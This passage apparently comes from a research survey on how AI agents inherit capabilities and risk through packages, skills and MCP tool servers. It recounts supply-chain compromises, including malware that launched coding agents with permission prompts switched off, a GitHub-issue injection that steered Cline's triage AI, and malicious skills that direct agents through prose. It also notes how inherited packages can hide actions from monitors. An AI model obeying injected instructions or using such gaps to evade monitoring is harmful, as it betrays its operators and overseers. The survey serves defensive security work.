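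Huang and colleagues found signs of file access in 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) whose main purpose was not handling files. This is a rough screening figure, because many servers have good reasons to store data on disk. The researchers confirmed 150 vulnerable cases by running attacks. They did not search dependencies exhaustively, so the figures don't show how much file access comes from deep in the dependency graph.

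A library's privileges become an agent's capabilities only if some input to a tool can trigger them. The analysis in *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) therefore starts from the function behind each tool. It detected 30 of 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in tool servers. For a narrow agent, starting from the tools should be more useful than listing every privilege in the dependency graph.

The input that triggers inherited code can be very ordinary, as with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the logging package log4j that became public in 2021. As Rahman and colleagues recount, log4j had gained a feature in 2013 for looking up names in remote directories. The feature could load an object from an attacker's website, and most developers didn't know it was on by default. Attackers only had to get the right text into a log message. If an agent's tool had logged its inputs with a vulnerable version, anyone who could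 influence those inputs might have been able to run code on the machine.

Even when an agent has a shell, a library beneath one of its tool servers can give it access that the shell lacks. Operators may confine the shell to a container, which separates it from the rest of the machine, but run the tool server outside the container with the user's full access. The tool server may also hold a database password that the shell can't read. Testers therefore need to know where each tool runs and under which account.

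An agent with an unrestricted shell gains almost no capability from a package, but it exposes the most to an attacker if the package is malicious.

### Whether an agent could write the code itself

One objection is that a capable agent doesn't need libraries because it can write equivalent code. Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, provide some support for this. With help from language models, they wrote 44 Python modules that use only the standard library, most of them replacements for popular packages. The modules cover areas such as web clients, data formats and encryption. About two thirds take at most twice as long to run as the originals, and some are much faster. Together they remove the need for 88 transitive dependencies.

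But a library can supply both access and ready-made functions, and writing code replaces only the functions. An agent that can run its own Python already has the standard library's functions for files, networks and other programs, so another package mostly saves it work. An agent that can't run code might write a working network scanner but couldn't use it, because it can act only through its existing tools and the code they depend on. The objection therefore holds for agents with a shell, which had little access to gain, but is largely irrelevant to agents with narrow tools.

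Ready-made functions can still matter to an agent with a shell if it is short of time or skill. Ding and Stevens's replacement for handling PNG images is 7 to 45 times slower than Pillow, which uses compiled code, and they left out heavy numerical packages such as NumPy and PyTorch. The model also needed a developer's guidance on design before it became productive on their largest modules. Better models will presumably need less of that guidance, and an agent with a compiler wouldn't have to stick to Python. For now, though, an agent might fail a timed test because it lacks a function that one installed package would have supplied.

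Inherited functions may also make an agent harder to monitor. If the agent writes a network scanner, the code appears in the record of its actions, where a monitor can read it. If a package that can scan networks is already installed, the record may contain only a short call to it, and the monitor would have to know what the package does. A control evaluation could therefore give a different result with the package installed, even if the agent had the same access and could have written the scanner itself.

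## Skills and tool servers that bring in further dependencies

An agent can also inherit code through skills and tool servers, which package managers do not track. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Adding a skill does not change the agent's list of tools, but its instructions may include installing packages, contacting online services or opening further skills.

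### What a skill can depend on

A skill's main file, SKILL.md, normally starts with a short header with a name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The skill's folder may also contain scripts. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a skill's dependencies into packages, other skills and services. An installation command in the instructions refers to a package. A line that hands part of the work to another skill may give that skill's location or only its name. A service can be a website's programming interface or a tool server that the instructions assume is available.

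Someone who asks npm or pip for one package also gets all the packages it needs. A skill is mostly text, so its dependencies are usually available only if the agent reads the relevant passage and acts on it, or if someone has already installed them. The text also grants no access. For example, the skill activator-authoring-cli doesn't name the GitHub tool server but leads to it through another skill, check-updates. An agent could change a repository by this route only if its operator had connected that server and given the server the necessary login.

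A skill's dependencies therefore indicate which packages an agent with a shell and access to a registry might install. An agent that can't run commands gets no new packages from a skill, though the skill's instructions may still help it use the tools it has.

### Rebuilding the graph from text

Jia and colleagues collected 1,434,046 skills in June 2026, about 87% of those listed on SkillsMP, a directory of public skills on GitHub. Their program reads a skill's header and searches the rest of the file for possible dependencies. An installation command counts as a dependency. A package just mentioned in the prose counts only if a registry has a package with exactly that name and the surrounding words suggest that the skill needs it. The program sets doubtful cases aside.

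It then looks up each package's own dependencies and repeats the process for each skill that the first one refers to. It keeps a list of visited skills to avoid looping. It doesn't follow services any further, so the graph leaves out the packages behind a remote service.

The researchers tested the program on 500 skills that two people had labelled by hand. Of the dependencies it reported, 92% were correct, and it found 98% of the dependencies they had labelled. It did almost as well on 100 skills with deeper graphs. The task is harder across the whole collection because 58.73% of skills share their name with at least one other, and almost all of the shared names belong to skills with different contents. When the text doesn't give a location, the program chooses the highest-ranked candidate, which may not be the skill that an agent would load.

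36.60% of skills have at least one direct dependency. Services are the most common kind (22.25% of skills), followed by packages (15.48%) and other skills (8.92%). Only 1.40% of skills have a header field that could declare a dependency, so at least 96% of the skills with dependencies don't declare them there. A reviewer can find direct dependencies by reading the whole file, but finding the transitive ones requires opening every skill the file refers to.

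### A few skills inherit most of the packages

The most extreme example in the study is the skill windows-95-web-designer, which refers to three other skills and declares no packages. Those three bring in more skills, and the complete graph has 1,938 components, of which 1,754 are packages. All but the three direct dependencies are transitive, so the amplification factor is 1,935 ÷ 3 = 645. For packages alone, with no direct dependencies, the factor is 1,754.

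Most skills are nothing like this:

| Amplification factor | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dependencies | 0.5 | 23.0 | 130.5 | 979 |
| Packages only | 0 | 47.0 | 350.0 | 1,754 |

A median of zero means that at least half of the skills measured inherit no packages. Jia and colleagues looked at some of the skills with the highest factors and found that they often coordinate other skills. A coordinating skill names a few starting points, each of which refers to more.

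The study also reports that 22.42% of "dependency-bearing" skills gain packages only through other skills. It isn't clear which skills count as dependency-bearing, but they are probably the 127,891 that refer to another skill. In that case, the figure is about 29,000 skills, or 2% of the whole collection. The study also reports that 30.41% of skills with dependencies have a loop in their graph, where skills refer back to one another. If that were a share of all 524,802 skills with any direct dependency, about 160,000 skills would have loops, which is more than the number that refer to another skill at all.

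Inherited packages look much more common when one counts exposures, meaning cases of a package reaching a skill. Of these, 71.87% for npm and 73.33% for PyPI come through other skills. These figures are compatible with a median of zero because a single skill with 1,754 packages adds 1,754 exposures. The npm package rimraf, which deletes files and folders, reaches 1,495 skills through direct declaration and another 5,160 through inheritance.

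An agent would rarely install everything in one of the large graphs. *Skill Coverage* (2026), a study of how much of a skill's content agents use, points out that an agent may complete a task with only some of what its skills describe. Jia and colleagues also counted optional dependencies. The 1,754 packages are therefore an upper limit for one unusual skill, and a single task would probably need only a small fraction of them.

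### Warning signs beneath a skill

Jia and colleagues searched the graphs for skills that security companies had publicly reported as malicious. They found matches for 194 skills, and 26 of those (13.40%) matched only through a dependency. They write that about 13.40% of skills inherit such signals, which would be more than 190,000 skills, but the percentage applies only to the 194 matched skills. The 26 skills are about one in 55,000 of the whole collection.

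The researchers also searched the text for suspicious patterns. They found instructions to fetch code from elsewhere and run it in the dependency graphs of 6,097 skills, or 0.4% of the collection, and in 64% of those cases the instructions appeared only through a dependency. For the other five families of patterns, that share ranged from 60% to 78%. The researchers call these matches audit signals, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Users install plenty of legitimate programs by downloading and running a script, so many of the matches are probably harmless. The results are better evidence of gaps in reviewing than of danger, since a reviewer who read only the first skill would miss most of the matches.

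### How much skills improve an agent's results

Even a skill that brings in no packages can make an agent more capable, because its instructions may supply knowledge that the model lacks. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without skills that people had selected. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

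The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), perhaps because models already have more knowledge of the last two. In cybersecurity the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%, but this covered only seven tasks. In the same software, MiniMax M3 with skills solved 53.0% of the tasks, compared with 51.5% for GPT-5.5 without them.

These averages are probably somewhat too high as estimates for ordinary use, partly because the benchmark's developers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) also argues that the skills fit the tasks too closely, and reports that the gains shrink when agents have to find useful skills themselves in a large collection. Li and colleagues do, however, screen out skills that contain a task's solution. A smaller experiment, *Shortening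 agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), found a similar gain for a small model, from 26.7% to 42.5% on 40 tasks, with wide margins of error.

For a safety test, the carefully chosen skill is arguably the right comparison, because someone who wanted to misuse an agent would look for the best available instructions themselves. A test without skills could then considerably underestimate what the agent can do, even though its toolset was exactly as documented.

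For the models tested in *SkillsBench*, people's written expertise added something that the agents couldn't supply themselves. Agents that first wrote their own skills and then used them scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills in the three combinations tested. Part of the loss came from the time that writing skills took away from the task, and in some runs the agent never found the skill it had written. Newer models may well do better.

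### How an application connects to a tool server

Tool servers, unlike skills, are running programs. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes how an application connects to them through MCP. The application and the server first exchange information about which features they support. The application then combines the tools from all its servers into one list for the model. When the model calls a tool, the application passes the call to the right server, though it may ask the user first.

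A tool server can run locally on the user's machine or remotely at a web address. A local server's code changes when the application installs a different version. The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time, without the user installing anything. Both kinds of server supply the names and descriptions of their tools, so those can change along with the code.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* looked at how 1,723 open-source applications manage these connections. It found that 85.2% of the applications keep their list of servers in a file, which typically gives each server's name and the command or address for reaching it. The most common file name, mcp.json, appears in only 30.7% of the applications that use files.

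Users can control the tools in two main ways. In 77.2% of the applications, they can switch servers or tools on and off in advance, which the researchers call an allowed list. In 37.2%, the application can wait for approval before running a tool. The remaining 20.0% have neither control, so the model's request is enough to run any connected tool. A language model did most of the classifying, but the researchers checked 30 applications by hand and agreed with 96.5% of its labels.

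The figure for approval probably overstates how often a person looks at a request, because 5ire, one of the applications counted, lets users approve a tool permanently the first time it comes up. Neither allowed lists nor approval prompts give much protection against changed code. An allowed list normally identifies a tool by name, and an approval prompt appears before a call regardless of which version of the server will handle it.

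The study did not measure how many applications pin their servers to an exact version. The closest figure comes from *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 2,660 agent setups on GitHub. Of the 1,063 that configure tool servers, 24.5% start at least one server package without a fixed version. The rest have not necessarily pinned everything, because a server at a web address has no package version to fix.

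Pinning the server does not pin its dependencies, so the next installation of a pinned fetch server could still bring in a new release of the `requests` library. Kapner and colleagues note that controlling transitive dependencies requires a lockfile or an equivalent.

### How often tools change after approval

According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol has no built-in check that a tool's definition still matches the one the user approved, and applications do not alert users when it changes. Researchers have measured such changes in registry entries, tool definitions and tool outputs.

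*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the official MCP registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of server entries changed in some way, but only 3.3% had a change to the description. About three quarters of entries never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. Entries for new servers changed most often. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) points out that Bharti's record ends on the day a major revision of the protocol came out, so the rates may have been different since.

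*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a much higher figure from the same registry. Of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, 51.1% changed what they advertise between versions. Those 4,547 servers are 21% of all servers in the registry, which is not far from Bharti's result.

Kraishan also calls 40.6% of the multi-version servers "silent" changers, because the meaning or destination of an entry changed while its identifiers stayed the same. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most of these servers had reworded a description that the registry limits to 100 characters. It matters more that 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

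Kraishan goes too far in concluding that a typical user's review is out of date on the day of installation. The median time to a first change was zero days, but that figure excludes servers that didn't change. Kraishan also seems to count from the day a server first appears in the registry, and many of those early changes are presumably developers correcting a new entry.

The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so neither study has data on the tools themselves. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions of 515 servers published on npm. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Some modifications only reworded a description. The average server also gained tools over time, so an agent tested with an early version might have several more tools after an update.

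An update can also make an agent less capable. Liu and colleagues had a language model alter 123 servers to imitate real updates, and GPT-5.4's task score then fell by 13.7%. When tools change, an earlier test result can therefore become too high as well as too low.

A small change to a default can alter what an agent does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of GitHub's tool server, which can create code repositories. If the agent gives only a name, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. An agent that passed a confidentiality test with the newer version could publish the same code if its operator went back to the older one.

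A server's tools can change their behavior even when its version is pinned. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests over eleven weeks to 59 tools on 16 real servers, all pinned to fixed versions. Seven tools changed their responses, three of them after a reinstallation at the same versions. Reinstalling can bring in newer releases of any unpinned dependency, so inherited code may have caused those three changes, but the changes alone don't establish this. The sample is also small.

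### Harmless tools that combine into something wider

A list of tools can also understate what an agent can do even when every tool works as described. An agent with one tool that reads internal documents and another that posts to a website can publish internal documents, though neither tool can do so alone. The same can happen inside a single server if each tool checks only its own inputs and accepts whatever another tool has left behind. The server's code contains no link between the two tools, because the model decides which to call and in what order.

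Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, built a scanner for such combinations and ran it on 10,121 tool servers with 90,200 tools. It produced 27,123 reports of possible security flaws, of which 8,422 (31.05%) involved more than one tool. The percentage is a share of reports, not of servers.

A random sample of 100 servers gives a better estimate of how common the problem is. The researchers tested each report from the sample in an isolated environment and confirmed 19 of 20 reports about combinations. They couldn't reproduce the effect in any of the 19 cases using only the last tool in the combination, so the combinations were necessary. The 19 cases came from nine servers, which, with a sample of this size, suggests a rate between 5% and 16% of servers.

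The true rate in the sample may be higher, because the scanner discards uncertain cases. A version without those filters led to 27 confirmed combinations instead of 19, but also produced many more false reports. On the other hand, the researchers collected the servers between April and July 2025, and some developers have presumably fixed the flaws since.

Zha and colleagues considered an attacker who can call a server's tools but can't change its code. An agent is in the same position, and it can try the tools in an unexpected order without an attacker's involvement. Any such combination it finds is therefore one of its own capabilities. A tester might see these combinations by giving the agent all its tools at once, but not by checking each tool separately.

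The scan did not cover combinations of tools from different servers, which may be the larger problem. The average server in the collection has about nine tools, which gives 72 ordered pairs (9 × 8). An application with five such servers has 45 tools and 1,980 ordered pairs, but only 360 of those pairs are of tools on the same server. Most pairs are surely harmless, but each server's developers can check only their own 72, and they don't know which other servers a user will connect.

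## Compromised packages that reached agents and their tools

Any package in a dependency graph can change with its next release. A compromised package is a legitimate package in which an attacker has gained the right to publish and has released a version containing malicious code. The package keeps its name, features and users.

The best-known early case of a malicious transitive dependency dates from 2018. The developer of event-stream, a small JavaScript package with more than a million downloads a week, had lost interest in it and handed it over to a volunteer. The volunteer added a dependency called flatmap-stream, and a later version of that dependency tried to steal bitcoin from users of a wallet app called Copay. Event-stream's own code stayed harmless, so a reviewer who read only that package would have seen one extra line in its manifest. The malicious version stayed on npm for about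 seven weeks.

### From a stolen account to an agent's machine

Attackers first need publishing access, which they can get by tricking a maintainer. In September 2025, attackers used a fake support email about two-factor authentication to take over the npm account behind the popular packages chalk and debug, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Attackers can also compromise a package through the build system, which tests and releases a project's code automatically. On GitHub, a badly configured build system may run code from a stranger's proposed change while it holds the project's secrets, including the token that authorises publishing. Datadog Security Labs reports that after attackers used a flaw of this kind against Nx, researchers found others in two more popular npm projects, cross-fetch and GraphQL-JS. GitHub also describes how a flaw with limited impact can give attackers the credentials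 for releasing software.

The attackers then publish a version numbered slightly higher than the current one. Without a lockfile, the next fresh installation normally pulls it in automatically if it falls within the accepted version range, even when the package is several levels down the dependency tree. The code then runs with the access of whoever installed it and usually searches for credentials first, because those give the attackers access to more accounts.

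Existing installations mostly keep the version they have, so exposure depends on who installs or updates while the bad version is available. An agent that builds a new environment for every task installs packages far more often than most people do, so it is more likely to install a bad version that is available for only a few hours. However, a disposable environment may also contain less worth stealing.

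### Six compromised packages

| Package | Date | How attackers could publish | How users installed it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | August 2025 | Build-system flaw exposed an npm token | Mostly directly | 4 to 5 hours |
| Cline | February 2026 | Stolen npm token | Directly | About 8 hours |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | Stolen PyPI credentials | Directly and transitively | Under 1 hour to over 2 hours (accounts differ) |
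| axios | March 2026 | Maintainer's npm account | Directly and transitively | About 3 hours |
| MemOS | September 2026 | Maintainer's GitHub account, then the release pipeline | Directly | At least 3 hours on npm |
| Tensorlake | October 2026 | Changes made under a maintainer's name | Directly | Less than a day |

*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces the attack on Nx, a tool for managing large software projects, to a GitHub workflow that ran outsiders' input with more permissions than it needed. The malicious versions of Nx ran during installation, collected credentials and posted them in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. If the machine had the Claude Code, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line tool, the malware also started that agent with its permission prompts switched off and instructed it to search for wallets and keys.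 Users reported the compromise publicly.

The attacker could use the agents with settings their owners had not chosen, but the agents gained no new capabilities. Testing an agent with its approval prompts on is of little use for assessing this kind of attack, because any program running under the same account can start the agent without those prompts.

Cline is a coding agent. Someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program. The only addition was an install script that installed OpenClaw. About 4,000 people or machines downloaded this version before Cline's developers withdrew it. Eight days before the release, the researcher Adnan Khan had described how an attacker could use text in a GitHub issue to steer the AI system that sorted Cline's incoming issues, and from there reach the project's publishing secrets. The attacker apparently used this method, so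 an agent was probably both the entry point and the target.

Of the six, this comes closest to giving the agent a new capability. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and once it was installed, a Cline agent with a shell could have started a second agent with its own tools. But a Cline agent that also had registry access could have installed OpenClaw on its own. The installation mattered more to an operator who believed the machine had only one agent.

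LiteLLM gives programs one interface to many model providers, so the machines that run it often hold keys for several of them. The attackers stole its publishing credentials by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build system. One of the two malicious versions added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even if the program does not use LiteLLM. Because of a mistake in the malware, each new Python process started another, and an engineer at the company FutureSearch noticed when a machine ran out of memory. A tool server in the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, without the engineer requesting it.

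This makes LiteLLM the clearest example of what a list of tools can miss. The list would have shown a tool server with an accurate description, yet the attacker got access to every credential open to the user's account, even though the agent itself gained nothing. It is hard to say how many others the release reached, partly because accounts differ so much on how long it was available. The anonymous guide coding-support.pages.dev gives more than two hours and three million downloads a day, but it also dates the attack to 2025.

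Axios, a library for making web requests, is among the most widely used packages on npm. Attackers took over a maintainer's account and published two versions that each added a dependency, plain-crypto-js. Axios never used this package, which was there only to run an install script that downloaded a program for controlling the machine remotely and then removed the evidence. Security companies' automated scanners detected the attack. An agent was exposed if anything its tools depended on installed a fresh copy of axios during the three hours the compromised versions were available. Here too, the attacker gained the agent's access without giving the agent any new capability.

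Attackers repeated the method in June against Mastra, a framework for building agents. Microsoft (2026) found that version 1.13.1 of the mastra package declared a new dependency, easy-day-js, which imitates the date library dayjs. The manifest allowed easy-day-js 1.11.21 or any later compatible version, so npm installed the malicious 1.11.22. Someone who checked only version 1.11.21 would presumably have found nothing wrong. Reading Mastra's source code on GitHub wouldn't have helped either, because the new dependency appeared only in the published package.

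### Malicious code in an agent's memory

The MemOS attack is unusual because the agent's normal work triggered the malicious code. MemOS is an open-source memory system for language models and agents. Its npm package is a plugin for OpenClaw that looks up relevant memories before the agent handles a prompt and stores new ones afterwards. MemOS also has a Python package, MemoryOS.

The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) summarises four security companies' analyses of the attack. The companies found that the malicious plugin started a hidden program when OpenClaw's gateway started and whenever the agent recalled a memory. The plugin gave that program the process's environment variables, where operators often keep passwords and keys, and during a recall it also passed on the text of the user's prompt. The Python version started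 the same program as soon as an application imported the package.

The program searched for credentials to cloud services, registries and source-code sites, and could receive further tasks from the attacker. This gave the attacker the agent's access and a view of what people asked it, but gave the agent no new capability. The attack didn't need an install script, so npm's new default of blocking such scripts, introduced two months earlier, did not prevent it.

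SafeDep, one of the four companies, concluded that the attacker stole the release pipeline's publishing tokens by pushing changes to MemOS's repositories. According to the Taiwanese news report *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026), those changes came from a maintainer's GitHub account, and the malicious versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on 23 September. Three malicious versions of the plugin alternated with two clean ones. 林 suggests the attacker was refining the program between releases.

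Neither account gives the time when the versions were removed. Zanki (2026) published the security company Socket's findings at 09:16 UTC in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*. The Hacker News cites those findings and reports that the npm versions were still available, so the last of them had been up for at least three hours and twenty minutes. PyPI had already quarantined its package by then.

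MemOS has about 11,500 stars on GitHub, which show interest in the project but not how many agents ran the compromised versions. The program contained functions for republishing itself, but 林 reports no spread to other packages, which suggests that its reach was limited.

A containment evaluation that used the compromised plugin would have run the malicious code many times. The agent might well have passed anyway, since the memory feature presumably kept working and the theft did not appear in the agent's record of its own actions. Catching the theft would have required monitoring the network traffic of the whole process.

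### How one compromise becomes many

The Shai-Hulud worms are malware that spreads itself using the credentials it steals. In one variant, according to SC Media, the worm looks for npm packages that the victim has the right to publish, adds itself to them and releases new versions. Each new victim who publishes packages can start the cycle again, so an infection that starts with an obscure package may reach users of a popular one.

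The first Shai-Hulud attack came in September 2025. In May 2026, *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reported a new wave in packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries with millions of weekly downloads. OX Security counted more than 170 affected packages across npm and PyPI. The affected packages included version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python library for Mistral AI's models, and guardrails-ai, which developers use to check a model's inputs and outputs. An operator who added guardrails-ai to make an agent safer could have given an attacker access to that agent.

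Evil Martians' *Here’s why you should care about how you release your npm package* states that a compromised TanStack package led to a compromise of OpenAI. The article gives no detail about what the attackers reached, and a compromise of the company doesn't imply that they accessed any model.

In June the same family reached at least 32 Red Hat packages through an employee's GitHub account, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Together, those packages averaged only about 80,000 downloads a week. GitGuardian found that the family then spread to the server library of Vapi, which runs a platform for voice agents.

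The August wave, known as ChainDrop, began with far more popular packages. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages while the list was still growing. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives more than three times as many packages. The counts come from different companies, but TechRadar's figure is close to Endor Labs' count of versions, so someone probably mistook versions for packages.

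Tensorlake, hit in October, sells cloud services that include sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). Its JavaScript library connects applications to them. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that malicious files entered the main code in the project's public repository under a maintainer's name at 01:20 UTC on 7 October. The project's own release system published them a day later as version 0.5.144. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) appeared at 02:54 UTC on 8 October, so Socket probably caught the release within a few hours.

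An install script started the worm, which took the usual credentials and the configuration files of Claude, Cursor and three other AI coding tools, including the files that list their tool servers. An attacker can use these lists to see what an agent can reach, and they sometimes contain the passwords for it.

The worm also wrote settings into other projects it could reach, so that it would run again when someone opened one of them in Claude Code or VS Code. Removing the tensorlake package would not have removed those settings. An agent could therefore run the worm in a project that had never depended on tensorlake, and that project's dependency graph would not show the worm. This still benefits only the attacker, because the agent's own abilities stay the same.

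Revoking a stolen GitHub token could cause further damage. On some machines, the worm kept checking whether the token still worked and ran more code, probably destructive, if the owner had revoked it. Cancelling an installation may also come too late. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) describes a wave that hit 323 packages from the @antv family of charting tools, in which the malware had already taken the credentials by the time users cancelled.

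### Publishing without a stolen password

Many of these attacks relied on long-lived publishing tokens. Npm's alternative is trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from a named project's build system and maintainers keep no permanent token for attackers to steal. GitHub considers removing long-lived credentials the most effective single measure against these attacks. However, attackers who control the repository or its build system can still use trusted publishing to release packages.

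Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a malicious release with valid provenance, which is a signed record of where and how a package was built. The signature was genuine because the project's real build system had produced the malware. Checking provenance would have exposed the Mastra release, whose contents did not come from the project's repository, but it gives no protection when an attacker changes the repository before the build.

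Trusted publishing also had a flaw. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that npm recognised a trusted repository by its name rather than its permanent identification number. If the owner had renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could presumably have registered the old name and published to the package without stolen credentials. The company Bloom Security found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

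The vulnerable packages had about 10 million downloads in total, an average of fewer than 7,000 each. Most were therefore obscure, and vulnerable packages are not necessarily malicious. But Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of them, which shows that agents come across such packages in ordinary work.

Bloom reports that agents install about 70 packages a month on a customer's typical work computer and up to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting transitive dependencies. It also reports two to three direct installations a day on developers' machines, which would be only 60 to 90 a month. The figures are consistent if the daily rate is per agent, since those machines run five or more agents. Bloom sells protection against this kind of risk and chose what to measure.

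### What download counts measure

In November 2026 the data company Databricks published a study of roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages that appeared between December 2025 and October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*, attackers had created 93% of the packages themselves, and the other 7%, which were legitimate packages that had been compromised, accounted for more than 99% of the recorded download exposure.

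The compromised packages, 7% of the packages counted, number about 380. For them to account for 99% of all downloads, the average compromised package must have been downloaded at least 1,300 times as often as the average attacker-created one. That is plausible, since most attacker-created packages have hardly any users, while a compromised package already had users before the attack.

The researchers counted a detection by their scanner only if a second source, such as a public advisory or an analyst's review, supported it. This should keep false alarms low, but malware that the scanner missed is absent from both groups.

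The exposure figure is weaker than the count because it is based on each package's monthly downloads at the time of the scan. For a popular package, most of those downloads are of clean versions, from before or after the attack. A bad version would add the same amount whether it lasted an hour or a week. The 99% therefore measures how popular the compromised packages were, and how many people might have been exposed if the attackers had gone unnoticed.

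The attack on chalk and debug shows how little an attack on widely used packages can steal. Expert Insights' *Massive Supply Chain Breach Hits npm* reports that the affected packages had two billion weekly downloads and that the theft came to about $500. That is about 12 million downloads an hour, and the company Aikido detected the attack within five minutes and made it public within the hour. The malicious code also only redirected cryptocurrency payments in a web browser, so an agent that installed it on a server with no browser wallet would have had nothing for it to steal.

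Download totals also count the same installation several times. Endor Labs warns of this with keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, which together exceed 450 million weekly downloads. File-entry-cache depends on flat-cache, which depends on keyv, so installing file-entry-cache adds a download to all three.

Download figures can also understate the harm. Companies often keep their own copies of packages, and many installations from such a copy may show up as a single download. The worms also cause damage that download figures don't include, such as the settings that Tensorlake's attacker left in other projects. OX Security found 379 GitHub repositories with stolen credentials in the first day or so of the May wave, while the affected packages had 519 million monthly downloads. The number of victims was probably above 379 and far below 519 million.

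Attacker-created packages can do serious harm despite their small share of exposure. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a copy of a sorting library that recorded millions of downloads in about three months and may have earned its author about €231,000 in cryptocurrency, several hundred times what the attackers got from chalk and debug. This is consistent with Databricks' percentage, because the three packages from August alone had nearly two billion downloads a month, and a few million is well under 1% of that. But it is a good reason not to use Databricks' 99% figure for exposure as an estimate of harm.

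For agents, the study's most useful finding may be that install scripts were new or changed in 78% of the compromised versions, against 4% of the attacker-created packages. Malicious code in the other 22% of compromised versions would have needed another way to start, as it did in the MemOS plugin. Packages that targeted AI developers' credentials made up only 1% to 4% of each month's total. Most of the attacks that have affected agents' operators were aimed at software developers in general.

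Those attacks come in bursts. Databricks found only a few compromised packages a month outside the three waves of May, June and August. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* lists 14 campaigns in all of 2025 and 37 in the first half of 2026, while Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* analyses more than 400 incidents from January to July. A campaign can include many incidents, so these numbers don't really conflict, but neither firm's total can be used as the number of attacks. The increase in Phoenix's list is probably too large for better record-keeping to explain fully.

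### Malicious skills and tool servers

Attackers have also published their own skills and tool servers, which agents' operators installed deliberately. In early 2026, researchers found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace where OpenClaw users share skills. Most came from a single campaign, which the researchers named ClawHavoc. According to Secure Blink, the campaign stole macOS Keychain passwords, cloud credentials, browser data and Telegram sessions. In *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape*, OpenSourceMalware found that malicious ClawHub skills targeted a wider range of people than malicious packages do, including people who don't write software.

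A skill can be malicious without containing malicious code. Unit 42 argues that such skills get around technical restrictions by giving the agent instructions, which it carries out with its existing access. A scanner that checks for suspicious programs may miss these instructions because they are written in ordinary prose. The agent gains no new capabilities, but the attacker now directs how it uses the ones it has. Control evaluations cover this case better than they cover the other incidents, because they are designed for agents that may try to cause harm, whatever the reason.

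An attack through a tool server can take less effort. In 2025 someone published postmark-mcp on npm, a server that let agents send email through Postmark, a company that had no part in making it. The first fifteen versions worked as described. The sixteenth sent a hidden copy of every email to the server's author. The tool's name, description and visible behaviour stayed the same, and the agent could not tell from the tool's replies that anyone else was receiving the mail. A tester would have been right to approve any of the first fifteen versions, but that approval would not have applied to the sixteenth.

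## Misspelled and invented package names

Attackers who create a new package instead of compromising an existing one have to get people or agents to install it by mistake, and a well-chosen name can be enough to do that.

### How a wrong name leads to a package

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name that resembles a popular one, perhaps with two letters swapped or a hyphen missing, and waits for someone to mistype the original.

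Many companies keep private packages on an internal registry. In a dependency confusion attack, an attacker publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on a public registry. A package manager that searches both registries may then install the public package, even if nobody mistyped the name. According to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, the security researcher Alex Birsan got into Apple, Microsoft and other companies this way. An attack on PyTorch, a machine-learning library, used the name of one of its internal dependencies and stole login keys from people who had only asked to install PyTorch.

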